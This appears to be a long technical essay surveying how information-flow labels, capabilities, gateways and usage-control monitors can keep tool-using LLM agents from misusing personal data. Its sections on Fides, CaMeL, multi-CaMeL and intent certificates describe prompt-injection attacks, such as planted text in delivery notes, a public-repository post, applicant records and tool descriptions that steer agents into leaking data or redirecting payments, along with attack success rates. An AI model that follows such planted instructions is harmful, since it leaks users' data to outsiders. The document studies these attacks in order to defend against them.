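Adding checks to an ordinary agent cut its average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and Fides brought it up to 50%. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names or opened variables it didn't need. Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, an early reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

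A better model can't complete the tasks that the policy is meant to block. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want an agent to do. Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on data in a similar way, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

Fides also had unusually good labels in the test. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which nobody could do for attacks that haven't happened yet. Fides hid data only because of its integrity label, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well hiding works for confidential data, and even less for data with a restricted purpose.

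### What the guarantee leaves out

Fides controls explicit flows but not implicit ones. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take one sequence of steps that the agent actually followed, and let $g$ be the function that turns the data before those steps into the data after them. Explicit secrecy requires

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ again means "looks the same to the observer". Noninterference has almost the same form, but it applies to the whole program, which may take different steps when the secret data changes. Explicit secrecy holds the steps fixed, so it doesn't cover what somebody can infer from the steps themselves.

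If the agent sent a standard voucher to everyone who had complained, its list of calls would reveal who they were, much like the voucher list described earlier. Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive for agents because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read secret data. That seems right for a general assistant, but without noninterference, the guarantee doesn't cover many of the ways a company might use personal data to make decisions about people.

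### The 2026 prototypes

Microsoft has since built prototypes that add label tracking to three pieces of software developers already use. The Model Context Protocol lets clients and servers attach metadata to their messages, and the prototypes use this to pass labels with tool calls and results. A client that doesn't recognise the labels can work as before, so they are easy to introduce but restrict nothing in that client.

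GitHub's server for the protocol can now label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This addresses an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants, in which a stranger's post in a public repository led an agent to publish material from a private one. Once an agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it to post publicly. But private files aren't always trustworthy, since somebody may have pasted a stranger's text into one.

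GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental setting that keeps one label for the whole context and checks it before certain tool calls. The setting covers only some of the tools on GitHub's own server and none on other servers. Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, can also hide untrusted results in variables and query a quarantined model. When a call breaks the policy, the framework blocks it or asks a human.

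For servers that don't supply labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between them and the agent. Someone must still describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that works out their labels, and choose or write a policy. It takes less work to infer labels from the hints already published with tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Microsoft hopes to agree on a standard with the protocol's community. It has published no figures on how often the prototypes block legitimate work.

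### How far labels spread

If the shop splits its work among several agents, restrictive labels can still spread between them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulator with no language model. They generated more than 9,000 artificial tasks, each with 4 to 20 interdependent tool calls, and divided the calls among agents connected in various ways. Some calls brought in sensitive data, and any agent that received it kept the restrictive label from then on and attached it to everything it sent.

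In denser networks, where more pairs of agents could communicate directly, a smaller share of tool calls either introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some. Across nine layouts, the correlation between density and this share was −0.96. The share was higher in sparse networks because messages pass through intermediate agents, and each one picks up the label.

A star-shaped network did badly for this reason. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, it affected about 5 percentage points more calls than a layout with direct links wherever a task needed them. If the shop's support and marketing agents communicated only through a coordinating agent, the coordinator would soon carry the restrictions of both.

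Using more agents helped because each had its own context. Restricting the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. These results give some support to the AEPD's advice to separate processing activities. However, adding agents can also add links to monitor. A fully connected network of 5 agents has 10 links, while one of 20 agents has 190.

No layout eliminated label creep. A step that uses the output of a sensitive step must inherit its label, and the simulator couldn't remove labels. Gregory and colleagues conclude that structure alone can't prevent label creep and that agents need some form of declassification. Their measure probably overstates the practical damage, since an agent with a support-only label can still do support work. Nine layouts are also a small sample for a correlation, and the simulated tasks were random graphs, unlike real tasks.

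### Planning around the policy

Fides doesn't tell the model which calls the policy will refuse, so the model may open a variable and then be unable to finish the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent built on Fides to avoid this problem. Prudentia gives the model the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. The policy engine still decides whether a call may run, so these additions don't weaken the check.

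Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Fides, argue that completion rates alone are an unfair test. Many commercial agents ask a human before every consequential action, so they say a system with labels should get credit for each question it makes unnecessary. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each design could complete without asking a human. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked about every consequential action completed 24.3%. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, Fides reached 50.1%, and Prudentia reached 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions on average across all the tasks it completed, while Fides needed 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than Fides, 73.2% against 75.7%.

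On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, Prudentia resisted every attack and never had to ask a human. Those tasks were easy for it, however, because they only involved commenting on or upvoting a post, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read the email once and endorse it instead of approving ten separate calls. This saves effort and may well get a more careful answer, since people who are constantly asked for approval start to give it without reading. But it concentrates the risk in a single decision, because a user who overlooks an instruction planted among the ten jobs endorses that too. Kolluri and colleagues did no tests with people and assumed that humans would approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones.

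### Who may release data

Endorsement raises trust in data, while declassification allows more people to read it. Kolluri and colleagues chose to leave declassification of stored data out of Prudentia because the decision to release private data depends heavily on the situation. They preferred to have the user approve each disclosure.

Microsoft's prototypes use a compromise called robust declassification, under which the agent may release data beyond its permitted readers only if its context is trusted. The sample policy for posting to a Microsoft Teams channel allows a message if nothing untrusted has influenced the call or if everyone in the channel may already read the content. Otherwise, the software asks the user and names the people who would gain access.

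The reasoning is that a release from a trusted context must be what the user wanted, because no outsider could have prompted it. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection but a poor fit for purpose limitation, where the user's own wishes may be the problem. When the shop's employee asks the agent to send discount codes, the request is genuine, so the rule allows the release. The customer, who gave her address for something else, has no part in the decision. Requiring human approval doesn't help much if the approver is the same employee, although a shop could send such requests to somebody responsible for data protection.

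### Following influence through the model

Label creep would shrink if software could tell which inputs a model had actually used. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, try to read this from the model's attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. For one head, the attention that output position $t$ pays to a stretch of input $S$ is

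$$m_t(S)=\sum_{i\in S} a_{ti}$$

where $a_{ti}$ is the weight on token $i$. They prove that, for small changes to the input, an ordinary transformer model can pass information from one position to another only through attention. If no chain of attention leads from a complaint to an email, small changes to the complaint can't affect the email.

In practice, however, attention is rarely exactly zero, and Xu and colleagues also prove that an input with very little attention can still decide the output. A model can also attend to an input without using it. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on labelled examples to recognise which attention patterns indicate use, and set its threshold so that it should miss no more than a chosen share of real influences. An input counts as used if the model copied or reworded it, or if the input determined a decision, so the classifier covers some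 of the implicit flows that Fides leaves out.

Sightline was tested on calls to language models from more than 2,000 groups of open-source programs, with another model filling in plausible values. With its threshold set to miss 1% of real influences, it missed about that share and removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. It took under a quarter of a second per call. Using one model to read another's recorded calls worked about as well, so the method could extend to commercial models that don't expose their attention.

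Only 12% to 14% of the inputs in those programs had no effect on the output, though, so few of the safe rule's labels were unnecessary, and Sightline would have removed roughly 5% to 9% of all labels. An agent with a long history may have many more unused inputs. On a sample of AgentDojo runs, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels while missing 3.9% of real influences, and an integrity policy that used its labels stopped all 34 harmful calls.

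The 1% figure is an average, and it depends on new calls resembling the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker has a strong incentive to write text that differs from those examples. I would rather use such a method to decide which alarms a human should see first than to remove restrictions automatically.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines agent runs after they have finished. It builds a graph of where each piece of outside data went, including into memory and back out in a later session. For each sensitive call, it checks the arguments for traces of that data, first looking for exact matches and then for similar wording or meaning. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the outside data had been replaced with something neutral. NeuroTaint could therefore detect that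 a complaint had led to a voucher even though the voucher quoted nothing from it.

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. Outside data influenced a sensitive call in 200 of them, and NeuroTaint found 187 of these while raising 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.928, while a baseline modelled on Fides scored 0.522. The baseline scored lower partly because it treats any path from a source to a sink as a sign of influence. This is reasonable for a system meant to block risky calls, but it scores badly when the task is to identify real influence. On an older benchmark that tested only whether an action was unsafe, the two scored nearly the same.

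Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved data that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory. It may also have trouble with repeated information, because it neutralises one source at a time. If a customer's complaint appears in both an email and a memory note, removing either leaves the other. Xu and colleagues found this weakness in a simpler removal test. Its accuracy fell close to chance on some models once the prompt contained two extra copies of the relevant text. NeuroTaint also works on completed runs, so it can help an auditor but can't stop an email from being sent.

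### Comparing the output with protected records

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) describes FlowSeal, which avoids tracing influence inside the agent's model. FlowSeal labels each sensitive record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. When the agent tries to send text to a recipient the owner hasn't approved, ordinary code intercepts the call and passes the proposed text and the relevant records to an isolated model. That model never receives the agent's conversation, and it answers only whether the text is safe to send or derives from a protected record.

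Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal after finding that agents with carefully worded privacy instructions still disclosed personal data when an outsider presented the disclosure as routine shared work. Agents given one such set of instructions leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items, and FlowSeal reduced this to 0.5%. Across all their tests, leakage with FlowSeal ranged from 0% to 3.3%. When they removed the interception and kept the instructions, leakage rose to 28.4%, which is good evidence for putting the check outside the agent's model. The Fides policy engine is also ordinary code, so they are mistaken when they write that Fides leaves enforcement to the model.

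FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, which required no sensitive data, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative. On tasks where the owner was willing to consent to a disclosure, it completed only 32.7%, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. In the shop, giving the courier a customer's address is an authorised disclosure of this kind, so a system that failed two times in three would be useless for deliveries.

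### Readers are not purposes

The labels in these systems record who may read data, who owns it, or whether an outsider could have written it. The systems block the call involving the seller's promotional list both because the delivery notes are untrusted and because the seller isn't a permitted reader of the customer's address.

The discount email passes the permitted-flow policy because it goes to the customer herself. A strict trusted-action policy might block it, since she wrote the complaint and the shop can't vouch for her text, but that policy would also block an apology for the late parcel. FlowSeal includes a purpose in its consent requests, so the owner can consider it, but its check on outgoing messages compares only records, text and recipients.

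Nothing in the design of Fides prevents a shop from adding purposes. Costa and colleagues allow any labels that form a lattice, so each label could contain an integrity value $t$, a set of readers $R$ and a set of allowed purposes $P$:

$$(t_1,R_1,P_1)\sqcup(t_2,R_2,P_2)=(t_1\sqcup t_2,\;R_1\cap R_2,\;P_1\cap P_2)$$

The policy engine could then block the discount email, just as Policy Zones would. If the shop had labelled its discount codes {marketing}, the engine could also catch one added to a reply about a parcel, because the combined email would have no allowed purpose. It couldn't catch an offer that the model made up, since that would carry no marketing label.

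Purpose labels would probably creep faster than reader labels. In the office example, Alex remains in every reader set because the agent reads only mail that he may read, so it can always report back to him. No purpose is guaranteed to be in every purpose set, so combining just two records can leave the agent with no permitted use.

The quarantined model's short answers would also need different treatment. Fides can accept a one-bit answer from an untrusted source because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. But one bit is enough to reveal whether a customer has complained, which may be all the marketing team wants to know. A policy that let short answers through would protect the agent from manipulation but still allow the forbidden use.

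Someone would also have to state a purpose for each task, as with Policy Zones. Fides treats what the user types as trusted, so the agent would send the discount codes if an employee described them as a follow-up to support enquiries.

Even if the employee is honest, checking the label on the data isn't enough, because the agent could take addresses from order records, which the shop is allowed to use for sales, and use the complaints only to choose who gets an offer. To catch this, the policy would also have to check the label on the decision to make the tool call, as the trusted-action policy already does for integrity. If the agent used the complaints to leave somebody out, the policy would have no call to check.

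## Capabilities: limiting what an agent is authorised to do

Capabilities can keep an agent from having a powerful tool, while taint tracking checks what the agent does with it. If the shop's support agent can't call the marketing tool, nobody has to work out whether a complaint influenced a marketing call.

### Capabilities, access lists and labels

A capability is an unforgeable grant of authority over a particular object. A program that holds one can use it and can often pass it on, perhaps in a weaker form that allows reading but not writing. Without one, a program can't act on the object, even if it knows the object's name.

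An access list records who may use a particular object. When a program requests the object by name, the system checks the program's identity against the list. The program can therefore use any of its permissions at any time while it runs, whatever prompted the request. Security researchers call this ambient authority.

| Mechanism | Kept with | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | the object | The support agent may open the order table |
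| Capability | the program | This run may read one order and write to that customer |
| Label | the data | This address, and every copy of it, is for support only |

A label on an order restricts what the agent does with the order after reading it, which a capability to read the order doesn't do. But labels don't reduce the number of tools that the agent could misuse.

Access lists and capabilities can record the same facts. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each object, each column is an access list and each row is a set of capabilities. But Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two are fundamentally different once programs start using them.

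### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is in Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*. It tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to files in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

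The compiler had authority from the company and took a file name from the user. Nothing tied that authority to the reason for granting it. With capabilities, the user would have supplied a capability for the output file instead of a name. The user would have had no capability for the billing file, and so could not have supplied one.

The shop's agent is in the same position when it reads the marketplace seller's delivery notes. The shop authorised it to use the promotional list, but the seller is suggesting that it do so. In both cases, a program uses authority it holds for one purpose to serve another.

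But capabilities solve the compiler's problem more fully than the agent's. A programmer decides in advance which capability the compiler uses for each output, whereas a model chooses among all the capabilities it holds, and planted text can influence that choice. If the agent can both email the customer and add her to the list, the seller's text may still lead it to choose the wrong action. Somebody therefore has to narrow the agent's capabilities before the model reads anything from outside.

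Rajani and colleagues also formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks, and related this definition to integrity in information flow. Fides relies on integrity to stop untrusted data from influencing a consequential tool call.

### How much authority a task needs

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions that its task requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the permissions an agent needs depend on the plan it chooses. For example, an agent writing a report could process approved records locally, or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require the outside service even though the report doesn't, so limiting the agent to the permissions that plan needs would still give it more than the task requires.

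They suggest comparing plans before granting anything. If $\Pi_q(g)$ is the set of plans that achieve goal $g$ with at least quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions that plan $\pi$ needs, and $G$ is what the agent already has, the agent should look for

$$\pi\in\Pi_q(g)\quad\text{such that}\quad A(\pi)\subseteq G$$

An agent should ask for more authority only if no plan can complete the task with the authority it already has. An agent that can trace a parcel by its order number would have no reason to request the customer's purchase history. But an agent may have to read some data to learn which plans are possible, so Zhou and Zhang propose authorising a limited exploration first.

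### Narrowing authority to the current request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, that narrows the agent's authority for each request:

1. The gateway takes the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages, tool results and memory can't contribute to the grant.
2. A classifier, which may be a set of rules or a model, turns the message into a certificate. This lists the permitted kinds of action (such as read, create or export), the records they may affect, any limits on the effect, and an expiry time.
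3. The gateway removes tools that the certificate doesn't cover from the list that it gives the model.
4. When the model proposes a call, the gateway compares the arguments and the expected effect with the certificate. It then runs the call, refuses it, asks the user to clarify, or holds it for review.

The gateway hides the export tool when the request is to summarise this month's records. If the request is to create an entry of 23.50, the gateway leaves the creation tool visible but should refuse a call with an amount of 2,350.

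The certificate resembles a capability with an expiry date, except that it can only take authority away, because every call must also satisfy the organisation's standing policy. If an attacker corrupts the classifier, the agent still can't exceed the standing policy, but it may get much more authority than the user's request justified.

The enforcement worked well when researchers supplied the correct certificates. They wrote 176 artificial tasks, 74 of which involved an attack or an ambiguous request. Without certificates, an unneeded high-risk tool stayed visible or an excessive action got at least as far as a draft in all 74 tasks, but neither happened in any of them with certificates.

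The results were worse when three open-weight models wrote the certificates and proposed the calls. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, no unsafe action went through, but the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request. In 24 of these, the certificate's limits on amounts or records were missing or inadequate. The absence of unsafe actions is also less impressive because the system completed none of the 108 harmless trials without human review. It produced a reviewable draft in 36 of them, and most of the others failed because the model's call was malformed. The researchers didn't test real models without certificates, so it's unclear how much of the protection came from the certificates and how much from the gateway holding changes as drafts.

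Most of the difficulty is in setting precise limits. In a separate test, the models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the right records in only 18% to 58%. When the researchers applied stricter limits to the recorded trials, they eliminated all 40 excessive drafts, but also 21 of the 36 useful ones. All three models are old by now, so newer ones would probably do better.

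As the paper acknowledges, a certificate also doesn't show that later uses of the returned data fit a purpose. In the shop, a certificate for tracing the parcel allows the agent to read the customer's address. The certificate expires, but the address may stay in a memory note. When an employee later asks the agent to send discount codes, the gateway issues a new certificate that correctly covers the task. Both certificates match a request, but neither records why the shop has the address.

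### Recording each value's sources and readers

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a record with each value instead. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) outlines how it works. A planning model reads the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A quarantined model, like the one in Fides, extracts values for the program from untrusted text. An interpreter, which runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

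For example, the permitted readers of a calendar event might be the user and the people invited. Its description might count as trusted only if the user wrote it.

For the late parcel, the program might look up the order, query the courier and email the customer. The seller's notes can't add a marketing call, because the planning model finishes the program before the agent reads them. A policy could also block the agent from sending the customer's address to anyone not permitted to read it.

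CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and its designers call the records it attaches to values capabilities. But holding a value with such a record doesn't authorise a program to do anything, so the records work more like labels. Like the labels in Fides, they don't record purposes.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program beforehand. Their software converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps it could take, and marks which tool each step calls and whether the arguments come from trusted sources. A model checker then searches every path for violations of rules written in temporal logic. One rule is

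$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message}\Rightarrow\text{recipient trusted})$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path". The agent may therefore never send a message to an address that came from an untrusted source. Another operator, $\mathbf{AF}$, means "eventually, on every path", so a rule can require the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. If a program breaks a rule, the checker returns an offending path and the planning model tries to repair the program.

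This helps protect privacy because the software can reject a bad plan before the agent reads any personal data. But the software has to make cautious assumptions, so it also rejects some safe plans. It treats a source as untrusted unless it can confirm otherwise, and it ignores the conditions that determine which branch a program takes.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo benchmark in this form. They ran both systems on the benchmark's 97 tasks, without attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. In the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times on whether to allow the plan. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL had information available only during the run, such as who could read a file. So the checks on readers, which matter most for confidentiality, mostly still have to happen at the tool call.

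They also wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, most of which took steps in the wrong order or left out a required one. The new check caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so this result shows that the new check supports a wider range of rules, but not that it has a better detection rate.

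The software can also derive rules from the user's request, such as one forbidding any change the user didn't ask for. A model identified exactly the required changes in 85 of the 97 tasks. This fits the certificate results, where models were better at recognising the kind of action than at limiting which records it could affect.

### Several agents working together

A group of agents can be vulnerable even when CaMeL protects each agent in it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a coordinating agent that asked one agent to fetch job applicants' records and another to send a summary. The coordinator included text from the records in its message to the sending agent. The sending agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so it followed an instruction planted in the records and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

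This weakness is provably general. If a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan, provided the agents can pass results to one another in the ordinary way.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of values. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see the values. Each value keeps its record of sources and readers as it moves between agents.

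To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack trials with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small, but every attack that succeeded against separate protection had crossed from one agent to another in the way they predicted. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without protection, so the benchmark may be too easy for current models. A determined attacker would also adapt to the defence.

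On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL protection lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the agent couldn't add a step to its program after seeing the data.

These experiments used no policies on sources or readers, so they test how well a fixed plan resists hijacking, not whether the records keep personal data from the wrong people. Multi-CaMeL also inherits a gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss some implicit flows and so leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

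### Permission manifests for tools

Operators may also want to restrict the tools themselves. Many Model Context Protocol servers run with all the privileges of the program that starts them, so a faulty mail tool could read every file on the computer. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives each server a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, much like an Android app's permissions. The user approves specific folders or web addresses, and the server runs in a container, an isolated software environment that blocks access to the rest.

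Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers, and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Most developers didn't reply, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 definite verdicts, 17 of which were acceptances. In a closer check of 48 servers, the generated manifests matched handwritten ones on 96.5% of entries. The container added about 0.6 milliseconds to each operation.

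The container blocked tools that tried to read private keys or contact undeclared addresses. It couldn't block misuse within the declared permissions, such as when a planted tool description redirected a payment through a permitted service. Similarly, a mail tool that is allowed to contact the shop's mail provider can send an apology or an advertisement.

### Can an agent misuse data for marketing without a marketing tool?

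The shop might argue that its support agent can't use addresses for marketing because it doesn't have the marketing tool. This holds for the seller's promotional list if only that tool can add names to it. An agent without the tool then can't add the customer, whatever text it reads. The shop can enforce this restriction without interpreting her complaint, tracking its influence or trusting the model.

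The argument holds only if the agent has no other route to the list. A tool that runs arbitrary code might provide one, as might a second agent that has the marketing tool and accepts requests from the first. Zhou and Zhang add that a tool can change while keeping its name and arguments. If the courier's tracking service began passing customers' details to advertisers, the agent's permissions would look the same. They suggest giving each tool an explicit description of what data it can send and to whom. The shop would have to review this description whenever the tool changed.

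Hiding unnecessary tools also does little to stop misuse of the ones that remain. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* reports a test of three models on 54 attack tasks each. With every tool visible, the models proposed unsafe calls in 50% to 93% of tasks. Hiding the tools that the request didn't need only lowered this to 44% to 70%. The paper's gateway stopped all the remaining unsafe calls once it also checked their arguments.

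Email is the hardest tool to restrict in this way, because the shop needs it for both support and marketing. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that allows an agent to send one particular summary to one person, but the system then issues a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts that permission, which no longer contains the limits on recipient and content. Keeping the limit on recipients would protect the customer's address from outsiders, but the agent could still include a discount offer in its reply about her parcel.

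The shop could replace the general email tool with one that accepts only an order number and a delivery status, and fills in a fixed message. This would prevent the agent from sending discount offers, but also from apologising in its own words or answering an unexpected question. A reasonable compromise might be to let the agent send fixed messages on its own and have a person approve any other email.

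Vague requests cause a different problem because they can justify overly broad certificates. If an employee asks the agent to "keep our customers happy", a certificate could plausibly cover refunds, apologies and vouchers. The gateway is supposed to request clarification when the classifier's confidence is low, but the classifier can assign high confidence to an overly broad interpretation. The standing policy doesn't help if it already allows marketing.

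The employee's request for discount codes is clear, and the agent needs the marketing tool to fulfil it, so the shop can't take that tool away. But it can limit which records the marketing run may open. Withholding the capability for the support memory would put into practice the AEPD's advice to separate memories. Restricting records is often a better use of capabilities for purpose limitation, because the shop can decide which records marketing may use before anyone makes a request.

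That protection lasts only while the addresses stay where the shop stored them. An employee could ask the support agent to list everyone who complained last month, which requires only read permission, and then upload the list to the marketing system by hand.

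## Usage control: checking each action against the session's history

Usage control can still restrict addresses that have left the support memory, because its rules apply after access and can depend on earlier events. To enforce its rule against marketing to addresses from support conversations, the shop needs to record where each address came from and whether the customer has since agreed to marketing.

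### Authorisations, obligations and conditions

Park and Sandhu defined usage control in 2004, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, as a generalisation of access control. A decision to allow a use can involve three kinds of test:

- Authorisations compare attributes of the user and the data, such as a job role and a security label.
- Obligations are things the user must do before or during the use, such as agreeing to share a usage log before playing music.
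- Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

Ordinary access control usually checks permission once, before access. Usage control can keep checking during use and stop the use if it is no longer permitted. Use can also change attributes, so a listener who has paid for five plays has four left after the first. The system can therefore use attributes to record what has already happened. For example, when the shop's agent opens a complaint, the system could mark the run as having accessed support data.

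In copyright protection, the supplier of a film wants to control what the customer does with it. Park and Sandhu point out that privacy reverses these roles, because a customer who gives a supplier her address wants to control how the supplier uses it. Their core model doesn't cover how the two parties would agree on the rules.

*Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) separates provisions, which concern the past and present, from obligations, which concern the future. It uses "obligation" more broadly than Park and Sandhu do, to include limits on what a recipient may do later. One of its examples is that a recipient must not process data for purposes other than the stated one. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner) explains that nobody can guarantee at the moment of access that the recipient will meet such an obligation.

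Pretschner and colleagues therefore sort obligations by what the data's provider can do about them. The provider can enforce some. For others, it can only observe whether the recipient complies, much as a traffic camera records drivers who run a red light but can't stop them. It has to trust the recipient to meet the rest. The provider can sometimes replace an unobservable obligation with a weaker, observable one. For instance, it's hard to see whether a company has really erased a file, but a log can show that the delete command ran. Breaking the weaker obligation must always imply breaking the original.

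Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues (2007) built a monitor for obligations, which was, to their knowledge, the first use of run-time monitoring for usage control. The shop is in a better position than most providers of that period because its own harness executes every tool call. It can block a forbidden use by its agent, whereas a company that had sent data to someone else's computer could at best hope to detect one.

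### Rules that need a memory

One tool call isn't enough to check consent, because a marketing email to a customer who agreed yesterday may be identical to one sent to a customer who never agreed. The same is true of erasure, the right under Article 17 of the GDPR to have personal data deleted, subject to exceptions. A reply that repeats a customer's address is harmless before she requests deletion but may be a violation afterwards. Cumulative disclosure also depends on earlier actions. An agent could give an outside service her postcode, then her order history, then her phone number, each for a plausible reason, so a rule against building up a profile has to account for what the service already has.

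Temporal logic can express such rules precisely. If $\blacklozenge$ means "at this or some earlier point", a simple version of the shop's rule for an address $a$ is

$$\text{marketing}(a)\land\blacklozenge\,\text{support}(a)\;\Rightarrow\;\blacklozenge\,\text{consent}(a)$$

If the agent learned an address in a support conversation, it may use that address for marketing only if there is a record of consent for it. Some versions of the logic also measure time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that allows a data export only if consent is less than 24 hours old. On logs the researchers wrote for the test, the monitor MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one at 48 hours.

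### C-Trace's event trace

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies this approach to the GDPR. Its system, C-Trace, records a session as a trace $e_1e_2\dots e_n$ of six kinds of event: user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. The monitor adds two annotations to each event. $C(e)$ is the set of data categories in the event, such as email address or date of birth. An extractor program finds these categories in the text and tool arguments. $\Pi(e)$ is the set of purposes the event serves.

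The purposes come mainly from a table that somebody writes in advance. One of the four test agents, Shopper, adapts a sample shopping assistant from OpenAI and closely resembles the imaginary shop's agent. Its policy declares three purposes and assigns every tool to one of them:

| Tool | Purpose | Data the purpose needs |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | support | email, order number |
| Refund an item | support | email, order number |
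| Notify a customer | support | email, order number |
| Order an item | sales | email, order number |
| Send marketing email | marketing | email |

If the user's request names another purpose, the monitor adds it to the one in the table. For example, a request to export data for analytics would also give the call the purpose "analytics", which Shopper's policy doesn't declare.

### Four predicates

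C-Trace tests each new event against four predicates, one for each GDPR principle it covers. With $D$ for the declared purposes and $N(\pi)$ for the data that purpose $\pi$ needs, they are:

1. Consent: if $e_i$ processes personal data for a purpose $\pi$ that requires consent, some earlier event must record consent for $\pi$.
2. Purpose limitation: $\Pi(e_i)\subseteq D$, so every purpose must be on the declared list.
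3. Data minimisation: if $e_i$ is a tool call, $C(e_i)\subseteq\bigcup_{\pi\in\Pi(e_i)}N(\pi)$, so each category of data must be necessary for at least one of the call's purposes.
4. Erasure: if $e_i$ is an erasure request for person $s$, no later event may disclose $s$'s data.

The policy can exempt a purpose from the consent predicate if the organisation relies on its legitimate interests, another legal ground in the GDPR. Shopper exempts the support purpose on this ground.

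The monitor sits between the agent and its tools. If an event passes all four tests, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise it blocks the event or, where the policy allows, removes the offending data and tests the event again. It keeps one trace of the events it accepted, which it uses for later decisions, and another of every event it checked, for auditors.

When the customer asks about her parcel, the agent looks up her order and notifies her, using only her email address and order number. Both calls are for support, so both pass. If the agent tried to look her up by date of birth, that call would fail the minimisation predicate. A call to the marketing tool to send the discount email would fail the consent predicate, because the trace contains no consent to marketing. Persuading the model that she agreed last week wouldn't change this, since C-Trace accepts a consent event only from the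 application's own opt-in or consent records.

The discount email passes the purpose limitation predicate, however, because Shopper declares marketing as a purpose. The predicate checks only whether the shop has declared a purpose, but the law requires that purpose to be compatible with the one for which the shop collected the address. A purpose label on the address, as in Meta's Policy Zones, would record that original purpose. If the shop relied on legitimate interests for marketing and exempted it from the consent predicate, the discount email would pass all four tests.

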